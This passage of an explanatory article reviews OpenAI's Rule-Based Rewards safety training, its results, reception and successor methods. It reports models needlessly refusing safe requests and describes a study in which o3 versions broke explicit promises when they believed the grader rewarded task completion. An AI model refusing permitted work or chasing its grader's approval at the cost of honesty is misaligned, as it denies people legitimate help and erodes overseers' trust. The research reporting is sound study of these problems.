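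Members of the research team then graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as calling for compliance and 70 as calling for a hard refusal. The prompts came from XSTest, a public set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column of the table comes from a separate automated test on 790 unsafe WildChat prompts.

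| Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals | F1 | Unsafe answers on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 | 30.7% |
| Human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 91.7 | 0.2% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 | 4.0% |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of answers without disallowed content and the share of allowed requests that the model did not refuse. A model that refused everything would score zero. The model trained with Rule-Based Rewards had the best F1, 97.1 against 91.7 for human feedback, because it refused far fewer safe requests.

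The human-feedback model was still the safest. On WildChat, the rule-trained model gave unsafe answers about 20 times as often. F1 weights both kinds of failure equally, so a developer more worried about dangerous answers than needless refusals might reasonably choose the human-feedback model. The helpfulness-only model's F1 score was only 1.3 points below that of Rule-Based Rewards (standard errors 0.8 and 0.7), even though nearly a third of its answers to unsafe WildChat prompts were unsafe. Much of this difference probably didn't show up in the human evaluation because most of the prompts were safe.

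The automated WildChat figures come from the same kind of proposition grader that supplied the training signal, which could favor the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards. However, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, ranked the models in the same order. It rated 14.3% of the helpfulness-only model's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the model trained with human feedback and 4.8% for the one trained with Rule-Based Rewards.

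The human-feedback model refused too often partly because of how the team had collected its data. A first version refused every allowed request in the test set. Only a third of the allowed prompts had an example of a refusal that raters had marked down, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data. The team added poorly ranked refusals and retrained the model, and the table shows the retrained version. Better-balanced data might have reduced needless refusals further. Mu and colleagues see this problem as evidence for their method, because the rule score directly penalizes any needless refusal that occurs in training.

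Safety training had little effect on general ability. The rule-trained model scored within 1.5 percentage points of the helpfulness-only model on four standard benchmarks. Its largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 75.9% to 74.4%.

### What made the difference

The team tested variations of the method on a smaller model, trained with about 0.5% as much computing power. In one test, they cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number they had labeled for the grader. Mu and colleagues describe the result as slightly worse than Rule-Based Rewards, but the gap in F1 was large, with 81.5 against 94.1. The helpfulness-only model scored 89.9, so training on this small amount of human safety data gave a lower score than using none. The comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets.

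Another test showed that training on good examples was not enough. After fine-tuning on the synthetic ideal answers, the model gave 56% of its hard refusals in the ideal style. That share fell to zero when the team continued with reinforcement learning but left out the rule score, because the helpfulness reward did not favor that style.

The rules could also correct a reward model that encouraged too much caution. Adding the rule score to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. A developer who already has such data could therefore keep it and add rules where it causes problems.

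The size of the grader mattered most for allowed requests. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for these requests, but in 5% for hard refusals. With the largest grader, both figures were below 2%. Models trained with larger graders also refused fewer safe requests and were about as safe as those trained with smaller ones.

Training on a higher ratio of hard-refusal prompts to allowed ones made the model safer but increased over-refusal. Soft refusals initially had poor style because only a small share of the prompts called for them. Raising the number of those prompts to match the allowed requests improved the style without harming the other safety results.

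### Limits and proposed remedies

Rule-Based Rewards suit behavior that developers can divide into clear, easily checked statements. It is much easier to write a rule that detects an apology than to write rules for a good essay. Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for the parts that are easy to specify, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. In their own experiments, they similarly used rules to discourage needless refusals and the reward model to judge how helpful an answer was.

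The researchers also warn that replacing human feedback with a language model reduces human oversight and may amplify the model's biases. They recommend checking the rules for accuracy, measuring any biases and combining the method with human data. These checks need labels from outside the system, because the grader helps filter the synthetic answers, supplies the reward and scores the automated tests. If the grader misclassifies one group's ordinary way of speaking as judgmental, the error could affect all three. The Gold set might not reveal the error either, because the researchers labeled that set themselves.

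## Use, reception and successors of Rule-Based Rewards, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI announced Rule-Based Rewards (RBR) on July 24, 2024, according to Louisy (2024) in *OpenAI to implement new AI models to rank its own safety*. Two days later, an ICML workshop on the Next Generation of AI Safety, held in Vienna, included a short version of the RBR paper. Kivlichan and Alex Beutel were among the paper's co-authors and were two of the workshop's nine organizers.

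### The Vienna workshop

The organizers' joint call for papers asked what the next frontier in AI safety looks like, how to evaluate it, and how to build strong safeguards for future systems. ICML lists the five trends they chose:

- agentic AI, where a system acts with little supervision and attackers may exploit it;
- multimodal AI, which raises questions of privacy, bias and misinformation in images, audio and video;
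- personalized chatbots, which may leak private data or create echo chambers;
- sensitive applications such as law, medicine and mental health, where people may rely too much on automation;
- dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that could help someone build a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack.

In the call that ICML published, the organizers asked for new work on synthetic data, content moderation and training methods, and RBR draws on all three. They also warned of "complex trade-offs between safety objectives and operational efficiency" across the many settings where developers deploy models. RBR addresses one such trade-off by reducing the human labeling that safety training needs.

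The schedule had four invited talks, and ICML lists Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's fundamental AI research, as one of the speakers. It also lists more than 70 accepted papers. Bang An and colleagues generated harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure how often models wrongly refuse them. Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion studied simple attacks that get past the safety training of leading models. Rule-Based Rewards were meant to reduce both needless refusals and unsafe answers, but the RBR paper's main tests did not include such attacks.

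Two versions of the short paper's abstract summarize its results differently. In one, *Rule Based Rewards for Fine-Grained LLM Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports "higher accuracy in safety-related performance" than training on human feedback. The version in ICML's listing reports comparable safety with fewer over-refusals. The ICML version is closer to the full paper's results, in which the human-feedback model gave fewer unsafe answers than the RBR model in every main test.

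### What OpenAI deployed

OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used RBR in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use it in later models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 16 months before the announcement, and its technical report describes an earlier form of the method, called "rule-based reward models". These were GPT-4 classifiers that used a written rubric to sort answers into classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. The classification determined an extra reward during reinforcement learning.

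The 2024 method keeps that idea but replaces the single judgment with separate propositions and fitted weights. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the method had changed greatly since GPT-4's development, according to VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*. The 2024 experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well the original version worked in GPT-4.

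Outsiders can check part of the method because Mu and colleagues released their code, the grader's prompts and sample synthetic data. Another researcher could run the prompts on a different model or refit the weights. But the published content policy is an example that, the team says, does not reflect any real one. The announcement also includes no comparison of a released model trained with and without RBR, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of ChatGPT's behavior is due to the method.

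OpenAI also said that developers could update the rules "without the need for extensive retraining", but this is true only of the rule score, not of the chatbot.

### Objections and replies

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted the full paper for its 2024 main track. VentureBeat's reporter was uneasy about putting one model in charge of another's safety. Weng replied that human raters need precise instructions too, because raters asked only which answer is "safer" will disagree about what that means. Once the instructions are specific enough, Weng said, "you're left with the same rules we give to a model".

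The team had trouble with its own human safety data, partly because the instructions were incomplete, which supports Weng on that point. But her reply deals with ambiguity, and the reporter was also worried about oversight. A rater can report a case that the rules handle badly, but a grader that outputs only "yes" or "no" can't, so someone else has to look for such cases.

The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* raised the problem that clear rules do not always exist, which OpenAI had already admitted. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, objected instead to the labor of writing rules by hand. Their method uses a reasoning model to interpret people's preferences between answers, then extracts candidate rules from that reasoning and combines them into a set.

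Automatic extraction makes sense for general answer quality, where nobody starts with a complete list of rules. It suits safety policy less well, because writing the rules is a large part of how a company decides what its chatbot may say. For example, rules extracted from the choices of the raters who favored the US hotline number could have required the model to repeat their mistake.

Besides changing a model's apologies and tone, RBR greatly reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts. Automatic labels decide which prompts call for a refusal, but the model doesn't see them, so it must have learned to tell many of these requests apart. It learned where to draw the line from those labels rather than from the rules about apologies and tone, and it may misjudge a request unlike those in its training.

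### Pleasing the grader

Any model trained against a grader may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

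Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

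| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on its prediction of what the grader would reward. However, the study did not test RBR. The o3 run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

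A defender of RBR could argue that its rules state what the developer wants, so a model that satisfies the grader also does what the developer intends. Mistakes are also easier to find in a written proposition than in a reward model. This defence is good where the grader is accurate, but RBR's grader was weaker at judging whether an answer was complete and accurate. Højmark and colleagues add that a model guided by its grader may behave unpredictably where it believes no grader is present. More varied training may not fix this, since such a model can score as well as one that follows its developers' intentions.

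### Deliberative alignment

In RBR, the grader reads the policy and the chatbot receives only a score. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published on December 20, 2024, introduced a way to teach the policy to the chatbot itself. The method is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Researchers first attach the relevant policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe examples. They then train the chatbot on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the chatbot has to learn the policy well enough to reason from it without seeing it. Finally, they train the chatbot further with reinforcement learning.

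OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series models and reported that they followed its safety policies very precisely. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024), which appears in Kivlichan's bibliography, describes models that reason about the policies when they receive a potentially unsafe prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called the method an important transition and noted similarities to and differences from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behavior that survives the training to the base model.

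Four people worked on both the RBR paper and the deliberative alignment paper: Alec Helyar, Andrea Vallone, Johannes Heidecke and Beutel. Kivlichan did not work on the deliberative alignment paper. This overlap is weaker evidence that one method grew out of the other than a direct statement would be.

### Safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the policy that o3 learned through deliberative alignment, which was to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. When given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

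Yuan and colleagues moved the focus to what the answer contains. OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing required models to refuse requests for "advice or instructions". Under the new policy, the test is whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' methods in general terms but not give a usable guide. Intent still counts in the clearest cases. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information.

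During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores an answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer can score highly for helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering safer alternatives. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward, r |
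|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview within the policy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

When scores are added, as in RBR, enough helpfulness can outweigh a broken rule. Multiplying them always gives a severe violation a score of zero, but an answer with a minor violation can still score higher than a compliant one. In the last row, the more detailed answer narrowly outscores the fully compliant overview, and its safety score would have to fall below about 0.78 to reverse that.

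Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with safe-completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe on the rest, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On malicious prompts overall, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the refusal model's, on a four-point scale.

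Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score. The human evaluation is better evidence. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

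OpenAI used safe-completions in GPT-5. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to safe-completions.

This was a clear change from the brief hard refusals that the policy in the RBR experiments called for. Even with new rules rewarding explanations and alternatives, RBR would have depended on first sorting each request into a type.

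Yuan and colleagues state that safe-completions build on deliberative alignment. They cite RBR only as related work, describing it as a way to give feedback on separate clauses of a policy. Helyar, Vallone and Beutel worked on both papers, and Kivlichan is again not an author.

Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give reasons and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse and makes the refusal more constructive.

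### Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer

Many recent gains in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes rubrics as a way to extend this kind of training to tasks without such checks. Researchers also call the program's checks "rule-based", but unlike RBR, these checks don't need a language model as a grader.

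A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. For an essay, these might include supporting the main claim with evidence and answering an obvious objection. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the results are combined into the reward. RBR's propositions work in much the same way, though Mu and colleagues considered essay writing difficult for their method.

Essays are harder partly because a competent essay can still be much better, whereas a hard refusal has little left to improve once it is brief, polite and clear. *Chasing the Tail*, a paper from ICLR 2026, analyzes theoretically why models learn to earn high rewards with poor answers. It traces the problem to rewards that can't separate excellent answers from great ones, and proposes writing rubrics that make this distinction, using examples that may come from stronger models. Rubrics can draw on such examples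 without rewarding their incidental quirks.

Rubric-based training closely resembles RBR, but that alone doesn't show that it came from RBR. Wang and Xiong's work is more directly connected, since they present their automatic method as an improvement on existing rule-based rewards.

Since December 2025, Kivlichan has co-authored OpenAI research on whether a model's written reasoning helps people notice misbehavior. This research includes Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).
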